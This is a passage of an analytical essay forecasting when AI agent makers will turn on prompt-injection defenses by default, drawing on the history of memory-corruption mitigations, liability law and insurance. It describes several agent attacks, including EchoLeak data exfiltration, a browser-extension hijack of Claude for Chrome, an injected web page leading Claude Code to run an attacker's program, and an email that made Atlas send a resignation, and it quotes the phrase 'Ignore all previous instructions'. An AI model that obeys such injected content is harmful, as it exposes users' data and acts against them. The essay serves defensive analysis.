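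A maker can instead offer a strict mode to people at high risk without disrupting everyone else's tasks. One example is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which turns off agent mode. This avoids complaints from ordinary users but leaves the default unchanged.

Approval prompts let the agent do the task but leave the decision to the user. Of the 41 defenses in the survey, 10 rely on people in some way. The prompts are least useful for tasks like the setup file, because the user has already asked the agent to run the commands, probably hasn't read them, and is likely to approve. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers readily approved even a command they had not asked for.

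Anthropic has since replaced most of those prompts by default with a review by a second model. Like DRIFT, the review relies on a model to judge which actions serve the user's request, so it can let open-ended tasks continue but can't guarantee that an attack will fail. One product is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers who have to choose will keep supporting open-ended tasks and accept weaker protection.

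Data-flow control may still become default in a limited form, as pointer encryption did. The forecast question on data-flow control requires it only for sending messages, uploading files and making payments. The user often names the recipient of these actions, so a rule like ROPE's would interrupt fewer legitimate tasks than it would for commands. A maker could apply the rule only to these actions and rely on the sandbox for setup files, so a forecast based on CaMeL's losses would be too pessimistic.

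## Incidents and liability

Running costs and broken tasks give makers reasons to leave a defense off. When a maker turns one on anyway, people often credit a disaster. The standard example is Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned on DEP for Windows' own programs in August 2004, a year after the Blaster worm. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help.)

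Worms pushed Microsoft to act, but the defenses it could turn on depended on what engineers had already built. This suggests that a forecast for agents depends on which defenses exist when the first serious attack comes, as well as on when it comes.

### From Code Red to Service Pack 2

The Code Red worm spread through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. On 19 July 2001 it infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2001), a statement to the US Congress by its audit office. The White House had to change its website's numerical address, and the Defense Department briefly shut down its public websites. The Nimda worm followed in September.

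On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wrote that employees should choose fixing security problems over adding features when they could not do both, and that products "should emphasize security right out of the box". He mentioned the previous year's viruses and worried that a flaw in one product could make customers think less of the whole company. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* later attributed the memo to Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU, an email virus from 2000.

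The memo set new priorities but did not mention any memory protection. Windows XP, then less than three months old, included a firewall, but Microsoft left it off by default for another two and a half years.

The Slammer worm struck in January 2003 and the Blaster worm in August, both through buffer overflows in Microsoft software. Blaster infected 336,000 computers in its first 24 hours, compared with 265,000 for Code Red and 55,000 for Slammer, although Slammer did its damage within minutes. These figures come from *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* (2003), given to Congress by the director of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organizations respond to internet attacks.

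Todd Wanke, who led the work on Service Pack 2, said in an interview for Thurrott's *Programming Windows* that Microsoft at first planned only to turn on the firewall and ship the result, which he expected to take three months. He recalled that Slammer and Blaster "had just hit", but he also dated an early conversation about the plan to June or July 2003, before Blaster appeared. If that date is right, Slammer and the earlier worms prompted the project, and Blaster could only have made it larger or more urgent.

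Microsoft (2003) announced the service pack on 9 October, two months after Blaster, and promised that it would protect against four kinds of attack, including buffer overruns, even on computers without the latest security patches. CRN's *Microsoft Launches Security Offensive* described the plan's memory protection as a defense against worms.

Unpatched computers mattered because attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after Microsoft patched them. According to *Oral Statement of Scott Culp* (2004), Microsoft's testimony to Congress, the Nimda worm appeared hundreds of days after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. Blaster came 26 days after its patch and Sasser, in 2004, only 17. Customers could no longer rely on installing patches in time, so Microsoft needed defenses that worked against flaws nobody had fixed yet.

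Microsoft had planned to release the service pack in the first half of 2004. Compatibility problems delayed it until late summer, and Sasser spread in the meantime, as Thurrott (2004) pointed out that May in *Windows XP SP2*. The default arrived about three years after Code Red and one year after Blaster.

### What the worms cost

Estimates of the damage are poor. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a Congressional Research Service report, compared figures from two companies, Mi2g and Computer Economics.

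| Attack | Year | Mi2g | Computer Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Code Red | 2001 | $2.62 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Nimda | 2001 | $0.68 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Slammer | 2003 | $1.05 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Sobig | 2003 | $30.91 billion | $1.10 billion |

Computer Economics and Mi2g gave nearly the same cost estimate for Code Red, but their estimates for Sobig, an email virus, differ by a factor of 28. Both companies sold security services, and outsiders could not check their models. Cashell and colleagues called such estimates anecdotal. They also compared trends from 1997 to 2003, when the yearly cost of attacks doubled according to a survey involving the FBI, quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose a hundredfold according to Mi2g.

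Pethia cited press estimates of at least $525 million for Blaster. The same figure appears in the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, but it probably comes from those press estimates and so doesn't independently support them.

It's safe to conclude that each of the larger worms cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. But the cost of an attack doesn't determine which defense it encourages. ILOVEYOU was the most expensive attack in the table by one company's figures, but it spread when people opened an email attachment, so neither canaries nor DEP would have stopped it. Similarly, if an agent lost a company's files by mistake, the loss would give its maker little reason to add data-flow control.

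### Processors with a no-execute bit

The hardware changed at almost the same time as the worms struck. AMD's K8 and Intel's Itanium processors already had the no-execute feature that DEP needs when Microsoft announced its plans, according to The Register's *MS to intro hardware-linked security for AMD64, Itanium, future CPUs*. AMD began selling the Athlon 64, a K8 chip for home computers, in September 2003, a month after Blaster.

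The chip makers also had a commercial interest in DEP. The Register expected them and the PC makers to use protection against worms to sell new computers. AMD branded the feature Enhanced Virus Protection and included it in all its 64-bit processors, according to Internet News' *Securing XP at the Chip Level*.

Most of the computers that Blaster had infected could not use hardware DEP. *Memory Protection Technologies* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) explains that on older processors Service Pack 2 provided only a software check on how programs handle errors, and that by default this check covered a limited set of Windows files. DEP would therefore have been an odd choice if Microsoft had wanted only to protect existing machines from another worm like Blaster.

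However, new processors cannot explain everything in the service pack, because neither the firewall nor the canaries that Microsoft compiled into Windows needed new hardware. Microsoft had already built the firewall but left it turned off, and the worms are the best explanation for why the service pack turned it on.

Other operating systems suggest that the hardware influenced the year DEP arrived more than the worms did. The Windows worms could not infect OpenBSD or Linux, yet OpenBSD turned on non-executable memory in May 2003, before Blaster, and the Linux kernel supported the new processors in 2004, the same year as Windows.

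Windows suffered far more from worms than Linux did, but it was no faster overall to make the three early mitigations default. Canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR took 6, 7 and 6 years to become default on Windows, and 8, 7 and 4 years on Linux, an average of 6.3 years on each.

Three mitigations on two systems are too few to show that incidents have no effect. Microsoft had more old commercial programs to keep working, so without the worms it might have been slower than Linux. Linux developers also knew about the attacks on Windows and may have responded to them. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the worms shortened the lags by many years.

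### The Morris worm

The Morris worm of November 1988 is the clearest case of a large incident that changed no default. It attacked Unix computers, partly through a stack overflow. According to GAO, it disabled about 10 percent of the US computers on the internet at the same time. No later worm in this record disabled a share close to that.

According to Pethia, the worm was the first computer security incident to make headlines, and the Defense Department's research agency responded by establishing the CERT Coordination Center, which started work within two weeks. But no major operating system turned on a general defense against overflows by default as a result. The first such default in the historical record is OpenBSD's in 2003, almost 15 years later.

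One reason is that makers had few defenses to turn on. The practical designs for canaries and non-executable stacks that later systems adopted date from 1997 and 1998. An incident can create demand for a defense, but somebody still has to invent it and make it efficient enough to use.

Vendors' default settings were another obstacle. By November 2003, worms and viruses had been spreading for 15 years and these designs were at least five years old. That month, Pethia told Congress that vendors often shipped products "with security features disabled". This let customers start using a product quickly and reduced support calls. He asked vendors to turn security options on and let customers change them, which is the opt-out default defined earlier.

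### Attacks on agents

None of the best-known attacks on agents has caused damage comparable to that of these worms. Most are demonstrations by researchers, who report the flaw to the agent's maker and publish it later.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was the first incident to get wide attention. It let an outsider make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Copilot's default configuration exposed its users, but that nobody stole customer data. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists no known exploitation as of 14 June 2025.

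Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could protect everyone without waiting for customers to install anything. In that sense, a default changed within about five months. But the fix repaired one product, and Willison had already seen the same kind of theft in a dozen others. Nothing in the public record ties EchoLeak to a new general defense such as data-flow control.

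*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes successful attacks on agents that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from the company Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension imitated the user instead of planting text for the model to read, so this was not strictly a prompt injection. Manifold rated the flaw high severity under default settings and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. It demonstrated the access but reported no thefts.

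The August 2026 finding is more relevant to defaults because it concerned Claude Code's auto mode, which had been the default for only two weeks. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the image leak in Microsoft's chat window, showed that asking Claude Code to summarize a web page could lead it to run an attacker's program. His test program only opened the computer's calculator. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and between 60 and 80 percent of the attempts succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

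Each of those percentages comes from just five attempts. Even so, they differ sharply from the result of the outside test that Anthropic had commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, probably because the attacks were very different. That test used a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger designed his attack for this particular product. Willison (2026) also notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs auto mode blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the harmful program.

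*Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes a failed attempt to repeat the result, using a harmless imitation of the attack run eight times against the same model in auto mode. The attacker's files reached the computer in six runs, but Claude never executed them. If each attempt had a 60 percent chance of success, eight failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times. Probably either the imitation was weaker than the original or Anthropic had changed something in the meantime. fatherlinux, a product manager who builds a competing defense, expected a skilled attacker to do better.

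Anthropic told Rehberger that Claude Code was working as designed. By his account, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It kept auto mode as the default and left the sandbox, the kind of protection Rehberger recommended, opt-in.

That decision may still be reasonable, since the alternative for most users was a series of approval prompts that people tend to accept. But the company did not change the default as the researcher wanted, even after a credible, widely reported demonstration.

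*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools to target agents with indirect prompt injection. The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October show that some have already attempted such attacks. Neither account establishes that a victim lost money or data.

| Case | Harm | Change to a default |
|---|---|---|
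| EchoLeak (2025) | Demonstrated, no known victims | Microsoft repaired the flaw for all customers in about five months |
| Claude for Chrome (July 2026) | Demonstrated | None known |
| Claude Code (August 2026) | Demonstrated | None: auto mode stayed the default and the sandbox stayed opt-in |
| Criminal tools and phishing emails (August and October 2026) | Attempted, no documented loss | None known |

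Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the older record. Researchers had demonstrated buffer overflows for years before Code Red, and Microsoft mostly responded with patches. Agent makers now mostly respond with patches too. They have also turned on some defenses without waiting for a disaster, as Meta did when it launched Muse with its isolation on.

Before auto mode became the default, Willison predicted that coding agent security would have a "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. If one happens, the most likely response is to turn on defenses that already exist. Claude Code's sandbox and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode are off by default, as the Windows XP firewall was in 2003, and their makers could probably turn them on within months, at least for some customers. Data-flow control is further from ready, so a disaster would speed up its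 adoption less.

### Why software makers rarely paid

Microsoft did not have to pay the victims of Code Red or Blaster, and other companies whose software let attackers in generally didn't have to pay either. The first obstacle for victims was the software license, which typically disclaims responsibility for defects and limits damages to the price of the product. American courts have often enforced these terms.

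In *Mortenson v. Timberline*, a construction company blamed a faulty program for a bid that was about $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the license limited the company's claim to what it had paid for the software.

Some victims had no license with the maker because they had never bought the vulnerable product, but a worm could still overload their networks. They would have to sue for negligence or under product liability law, where the economic loss rule would usually apply. This rule varies by state, but it generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses when the defect caused no injury and no damage to other property. Most of the harm from worms was financial, in the form of lost working time and sales.

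A software maker could also blame the criminal who had written the worm and, often, the victim who had failed to install a patch. Blaster's victims had had 26 days to install one.

The victims therefore bore most of the cost. Cashell and colleagues review four studies of share prices, which found that the companies attackers had broken into, rather than those that had written the software, lost between 1 and 5 percent of their market value in the days after news of an attack. The losses reached 15 percent when attackers took financial data such as credit card numbers. One of the studies found that the share prices of security companies rose by 1.4 percent.

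Victims also had reasons to keep quiet. Cashell and colleagues list lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of attracting more attackers. Their silence made it harder for buyers to learn which products were unsafe and choose others.

The pressure that did reach makers came through their reputations and their largest customers. In his memo, Gates writes about trust and never mentions lawsuits. Pethia urged the US government to use its purchasing power by signing contracts that held vendors responsible for security defects. This kind of pressure works best on a company with a famous name and big institutional buyers. It has much less effect on a maker of cheap routers, which may help explain the firmware record described earlier.

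### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is about to remove some of these obstacles for consumers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this date from 9 December.

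The directive covers hosted agents, since under Recital 13 software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or the maker supplies it as an online service. If an agent was already on the market before the start date, the new rules would probably apply to it only after a substantial modification, so the date on which they begin to apply to a particular agent may be disputed.

Several of the old legal defenses no longer work under the directive. A contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to the injured person, and an attacker's involvement does not reduce it. The maker also remains responsible for failing to provide security updates while it controls the product. This matters a great deal for hosted agents, because their makers control them for as long as the agents run.

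The victim still has to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A maker could argue that no agent resists every injection and that nobody can expect perfection. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so if one company turns on a sandbox, competitors' agents without one would not automatically be defective. In the victim's favor, a court must consider foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements. Makers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but people have known about prompt injection since 2022.

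The directive's greatest limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The directive's recitals exclude purely economic loss and privacy violations as grounds for a claim. The table shows how these rules apply to some things an injected agent might do.

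| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Sends a private mailbox to a stranger | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| Pays a false invoice | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Causes a medically recognized psychological injury | Yes, if the agent was defective |

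The main dangers of prompt injection are theft of data and money, which the directive mostly doesn't cover. Other laws may help, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It lets people claim compensation for misuse of their personal data, but the claim is against the organizations that control or process the data. When a business uses an agent on its customers' email, the claim would usually be against the business first and perhaps its supplier.

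Where the directive does apply, the victim can choose whom to sue. Suppose a small American company builds a personal agent on another company's model, and a prompt injection in an email makes the agent delete a European customer's photographs. The company that sells the agent is liable as its manufacturer. The model's maker is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Because both companies are outside the EU, an importer or an authorized representative in the EU can be liable as well. The customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others.

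These rules give the seller of an agent a reason to demand a safer model, and the model's maker a reason to care how others use it. A court may reduce the award if the customer was at fault, for example by switching off the agent's checks. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so the volunteers behind an open-source agent would usually owe nothing, but a company that sold a product containing the same software could still be liable.

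### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers who sell products with digital elements in the EU to supply them in a secure default configuration, unless the product is made to order for a business customer that agrees otherwise. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act's essential requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

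The Act covers hosted agents more narrowly than the directive does. It applies to hardware and software products, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that a product needs to perform its functions. Claude Code is a program that people install, so it should be covered, together with the servers that run its model. Phone apps and browser extensions should be covered for the same reason. An agent that people reach only through a website is probably outside the Act. Most of the eight agents in the forecast questions have some installed component, so few of their makers could ignore the Act.

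The Act does not mention prompt injection or specify which defenses a secure default must include. Manufacturers have to assess the risks of their own products, and technical standards will specify some of the details. A manufacturer might argue that a well-trained model and an automated check are secure enough without a sandbox. The Act is therefore more likely to speed up the adoption of containment, an established technique with few drawbacks for users, than of data-flow control.

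The two laws also reinforce each other, because under the directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. From the end of 2027, a maker that ships an insecure default could face a fine under the Act and find it harder to defend against a consumer's claim under the directive.

Part of the Act has been in force since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. These reports could eventually provide better evidence of harm than researchers' demonstrations do, if the authorities publish enough of them.

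### American law and insurance

American law has changed less. Contracts and the economic loss rule still protect makers against many of the claims that would arise from a prompt injection attack on an agent. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, and treated its app as a product for claims about the app's design. The ruling supports the view that a hosted AI service can be a product, but the case was about a teenager's death, so it did not test whether somebody could recover stolen money.

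Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defenses, including that the agent was not defective or that something else caused the loss. American courts have not settled how to divide the cost of a prompt injection among the model's maker, the agent's developer and the business that used it.

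Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure to adopt defenses. In 2004, Cashell and colleagues reported that most insurers had excluded cyberattacks from standard business policies. Some then sold separate policies, but that market grew slowly because insurers had too little data on losses to price them confidently.

In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An ordinary policy may therefore not pay when a business's AI agent harms a customer. A separate cyber policy might, but many such policies cover unauthorized access. An injected agent uses access that its owner granted, so the harm might not be covered.

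Insurers can also make a defense a condition of coverage, as many did with multi-factor login for company accounts. But few losses from prompt injection have been documented, so insurers have little evidence of which defenses reduce them. The condition would at first bind the businesses that buy the insurance. It would affect the agents' makers only when enough of those businesses refused to buy an agent without the defense.

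## Whether memory-corruption history is a fair guide

The forecast's fourth premise is that the factors that lengthened or shortened past lags affect agents similarly. Running costs, broken tasks and weak liability all have close counterparts for agents. But prompt injection may be harder to contain than memory corruption, and its defenses may be too weak to be worth turning on. Agent makers can also change their products much faster than Microsoft could change Windows.

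### Separating instructions from data inside a model

With non-executable memory, the processor enforces the separation of code and data. Pirch and colleagues see research on prompt injection defenses as an attempt to build the same separation for language models. They write that "no widely adopted solution" exists as of May 2026.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more pessimistic argument by David C, a technical director there. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* says that databases and processors already handle instructions and data differently, so a fix only has to enforce that difference. A language model just predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

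The post still recommends marking untrusted text and, above all, using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. Under one rule it endorses, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, its developers should perhaps not use a language model. This advice supports turning on several imperfect defenses and not trusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

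Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that there is a limit. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a stranger. Suppose an ideal judge has to decide from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and that both kinds are equally common. The judge's lowest possible error rate is:

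error = ½ × (1 − *TV*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal judge is wrong 5 percent of the time. The untrusted text also affects which tools the model chooses, because a useful model has to read it. Training can reduce that influence, but an attacker can phrase the same request in practically unlimited ways, and training covers only a finite number of them.

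The proof is weaker than the paper's phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests. It assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model, and its last step shows only that training provides no guarantee, which is true of almost anything a model learns. It doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed, and in the paper's own test, two small models refused all five injections. The proof also exempts systems in which software outside the model authorizes tool calls, which would include CaMeL.

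Other researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of text inside the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of text from outside by a quarter turn, changing each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). An attacker can't forge this rotation by typing special words, because the software decides what to rotate based on where the text came from. The researchers trained six small models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. On average, the attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another.

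Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. But ASIDE's results suggest that reliably labeling text as data is not enough. The model can identify which text is data and still follows some instructions in it, while a processor never runs memory marked as data.

The lack of a hard boundary inside the model is a serious problem for defenses that rely on training, but much less so for those that rely on containment. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user, and operating systems have always had to withstand users who misbehave. The researchers tried five attacks that a sandbox should stop, aimed at agents' files, settings and credentials. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox, and none succeeded against Nanobot, another open-source agent, with its sandbox turned on. The sandbox works only on Linux, and because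 of this ordinary compatibility problem, Nanobot's developers leave it off by default.

Data-flow control also works outside the model, so its main obstacle is that it makes agents less flexible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this loss of flexibility to formal limits on an agent's actions in general.

### Whether weak defenses become default

An agent's maker might decide that no existing defense is good enough to turn on. Willison (2025) argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is not enough, noting that the fix for SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly. Model training and detectors miss some attacks even when developers use them correctly.

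Some operating system developers supported defenses that they did not expect to provide strong security. In August 2001, Artur Grabowski added code to OpenBSD that shifted the stack by a small random amount. He wrote that the change "doesn't really give any real security", but that it would hinder unskilled attackers and was "really cheap". OpenBSD turned it on by default six months later. In 2011, a PaX developer said that address space layout randomization (ASLR) was worth using "due to its low cost, not due to its high benefit". Both remarks appear in the history of ASLR on isopenbsdsecu.re.

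Microsoft defended DEP and ASLR in similar terms. Its *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2011) said they made it "difficult and costly" to exploit a flaw, and urged reluctant businesses and software makers to adopt them. The company's *Software defense* (2013) acknowledged that attackers could get around both in some situations. Microsoft kept both on and strengthened ASLR. Before Windows 8, an attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing where a 64-bit program's code would load. Windows 8 reduced this to 1 in 131,072 for most of its own 64-bit programs.

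The older figure allows a comparison with current models. An attacker who tried 15 different addresses would have found the right one about 6 percent of the time (15/256). Gray Swan estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 injections would succeed against GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because a wrong guess at an address usually crashed the program, which somebody might notice, while a failed injection may leave no visible sign. Attackers also preferred to make a program leak its addresses, which removed the need to guess. Even so, the best-trained models seem about as hard to beat by repeated attempts as a defense that Microsoft considered worth turning on by default.

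Agent makers learn about the weaknesses of their defenses much sooner than software makers did with memory corruption. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert report in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that researchers took more than a decade to show that randomizing code could not by itself stop attacks that reuse a program's own code. Nasr and colleagues defeated Meta SecAlign, a prompt injection defense, three months after its publication. An agent maker may hesitate to promote a defense that researchers have already broken.

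However, a broken defense can still be useful. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers judge attacks and defenses by different standards, since an attack has to work only once while a defense has to withstand every attack anyone tries. Together, 16 surveys of AI security cited 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses. That imbalance doesn't prove that reviewers are unfair to defenses, but the standards do differ, and an agent maker who wants fewer successful attacks can reasonably accept a defense that some attacks still get past.

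OpenAI appears willing to deploy defenses that don't stop every attack. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the company aims to keep making attacks harder, which is close to Microsoft's argument of 2011. By then, OpenAI had given every user of Atlas, its web browser, a model with additional training against injections. Willison's standard is good for judging whether users are safe, but it is a poor predictor of which defenses makers will turn on by default.

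### How quickly makers can change an agent

Memory-corruption history is a better guide when the lag is measured from the first design of a defense than from early warnings about the attack. Pant and colleagues estimate that engineers needed about three decades to develop a mature set of defenses against buffer overflows. The same interval counted from 2022, when Willison named prompt injection, would end in the early 2050s. But in their account, 26 of those years passed between an early warning in 1972 and StackGuard in 1998, so software makers had no practical canary to adopt for most of the period. Agent developers have largely avoided that wait, because Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern only seven months after naming the attack.

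Makers of hosted agents can also distribute a defense quickly. In tests of Atlas, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new model against such attacks and moved all Atlas users to it. By contrast, DEP required new processors, and stack canaries required recompiling each program.

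Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as an opt-in preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default 143 days later, on 14 August. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reported the change a few days beforehand. Canaries took about three years to go from opt-in to default in Microsoft's compiler. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly agent defenses become default, because auto mode also removed approval prompts that annoyed users.

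Being able to update a model quickly doesn't help if nobody knows how to fix it. Williams-King and colleagues report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the system prompt of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI ran those models on its own servers and could have replaced them at any time.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. A weekly model update therefore does not necessarily improve the model.

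Agent products also change quickly. When Pirch and colleagues chose the most popular open-source agent of each of four types in May 2026, the oldest was less than seven months old and the other three dated from February and March. Each new agent starts with its own defaults, and each new ability, such as signing in with saved passwords, may need a defense its maker has not yet built. By contrast, a mitigation that Microsoft turned on in 2004 still protected much the same kind of program in 2010, although Windows had gained features.

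Competition may also push makers toward weaker defaults. A programmer who finds one agent's checks tiresome can easily try another, while few people could replace Windows because they disliked DEP. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability. Anthropic also says that in organizations that adopted auto mode, the people using it completed about 25 percent more code changes. Those people may have been more productive anyway, but a maker can easily advertise such a figure.

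Hosting therefore speeds up making a working defense the default much more than it speeds up finding one. It helps least with agents that people run on their own computers, because those people may never install the update.

### Other precedents

SQL injection is the best-documented alternative to memory corruption as a reference class. Programmers can prevent it with prepared statements, which send the command and the data separately. David C writes that the attack was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern, with developers adding AI to most applications before they have learned to limit the damage.

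The slow spread of prepared statements is a discouraging precedent, because they took little effort to use and were completely effective. They spread slowly because each website's developers had to change their own code.

The table adds three more precedents. Their dates are approximate and come from general knowledge of the products, not from a study of adoption, so these precedents are weaker evidence than the record for memory corruption.

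| Precedent | Starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared statements | First report of SQL injection, 1998 | Attacks peaked, around 2010 | At least 12 years |
| Browser sandboxing | Research sandbox for browsers' helper programs, 1996 | On by default in Chrome, 2008, and Firefox, about 2017 | 12 and 21 years |
| Encrypted web traffic | Netscape's encryption protocol, 1995 | Half of the pages that Firefox users loaded, about 2017 | 22 years |
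| Multi-factor login | Google offered it to all account holders, 2011 | Google began enrolling people automatically, 2021 | 10 years |

These end points measure different things. The encryption figure is a share of use, while the SQL injection figure marks the peak of the attacks, because there is no single date when prepared statements became normal. The figure for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, starts late, because companies had used similar systems since the 1980s.

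The reasons for the delays are more informative than the exact figures. Chrome was a new browser, so Google could design it around a sandbox, while Mozilla had to rework an existing browser and its extensions. Every website owner had to act for encryption to spread, and many had to pay for a certificate until free ones became common. Multi-factor login added a step for users and could lock them out of their accounts.

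*Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) gives a much shorter estimate, that users go about two to three years without an effective product after a new threat is defined. The estimate comes from a search for articles and patents on five kinds of threat, and it assumes that a product follows at least a year after the first patent application.

The study's own table supports a longer wait. The gap between the first report of a threat and the first patent application was two years for both denial-of-service attacks from many computers and "advanced persistent threats" (long, targeted intrusions). It was five years for networks of hijacked computers, six for SQL injection and 17 for phishing. The median is five years, or six with the extra year for a product. The study dates the first phishing report to 1987 in the table and 1996 in the text, but the median is the same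 either way. Patents are also a doubtful measure, since a programmer could use prepared statements against SQL injection without anyone patenting a product.

Prompt injection defenses have so far moved at the faster of these speeds. OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in a product in July 2024, 22 months after Willison named the attack, although many known attacks still got through. The estimate of two to three years is best used as a minimum, because shipping a defense in one product is much easier than making it the default in most agents.

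### Matching precedents to agent defenses

Model training most resembles ASLR. Both put little burden on users, make attacks harder without ruling them out, and can be added for everyone by the platform's supplier. ASLR took two years to become default in any system and six to become default in two of Windows, Linux and phones. Training seems to be progressing at a similar pace. StruQ appeared in February 2024, and the system card for Astra, the first model known to meet the forecast's 10 percent limit, came out two years and seven months later.

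For containment, browser sandboxing is the closest match, because a browser also has to process content from strangers on a machine full of private files. Muse and other agents that run on their maker's computers are in Chrome's position, while agents that already run on users' computers are in Firefox's. Mozilla needed about nine years to follow Chrome. Those nine years are a better guide than the full 21 years, because agent makers don't have to invent the sandbox.

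Data-flow control does much the same job as prepared statements, and it also requires developers to restructure their programs. If every outside service had to label its data, encrypted web traffic would be the better comparison, and data-flow control could take 22 years to become default. The eight agents in the forecast questions probably don't need those labels, since each maker can treat all outside content as untrusted. Businesses that build agents from many other companies' tools may need them.

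Approval prompts and strict modes such as Lockdown Mode are most like multi-factor login, because they make a product safer but less convenient to use. None of the three forecast questions depends on them.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. It adds each lag to the year of the first suitable design, using 2023 for containment because Greshake and colleagues described the indirect attack that year. The third column uses 7.5 years, the median lag among memory-corruption mitigations that reached two of the three platforms.

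| Defense | Starting year | Date from the general median | Closest precedent | Date from that precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 2024 | 2031–32 | ASLR, 2 to 6 years | 2026–2030 |
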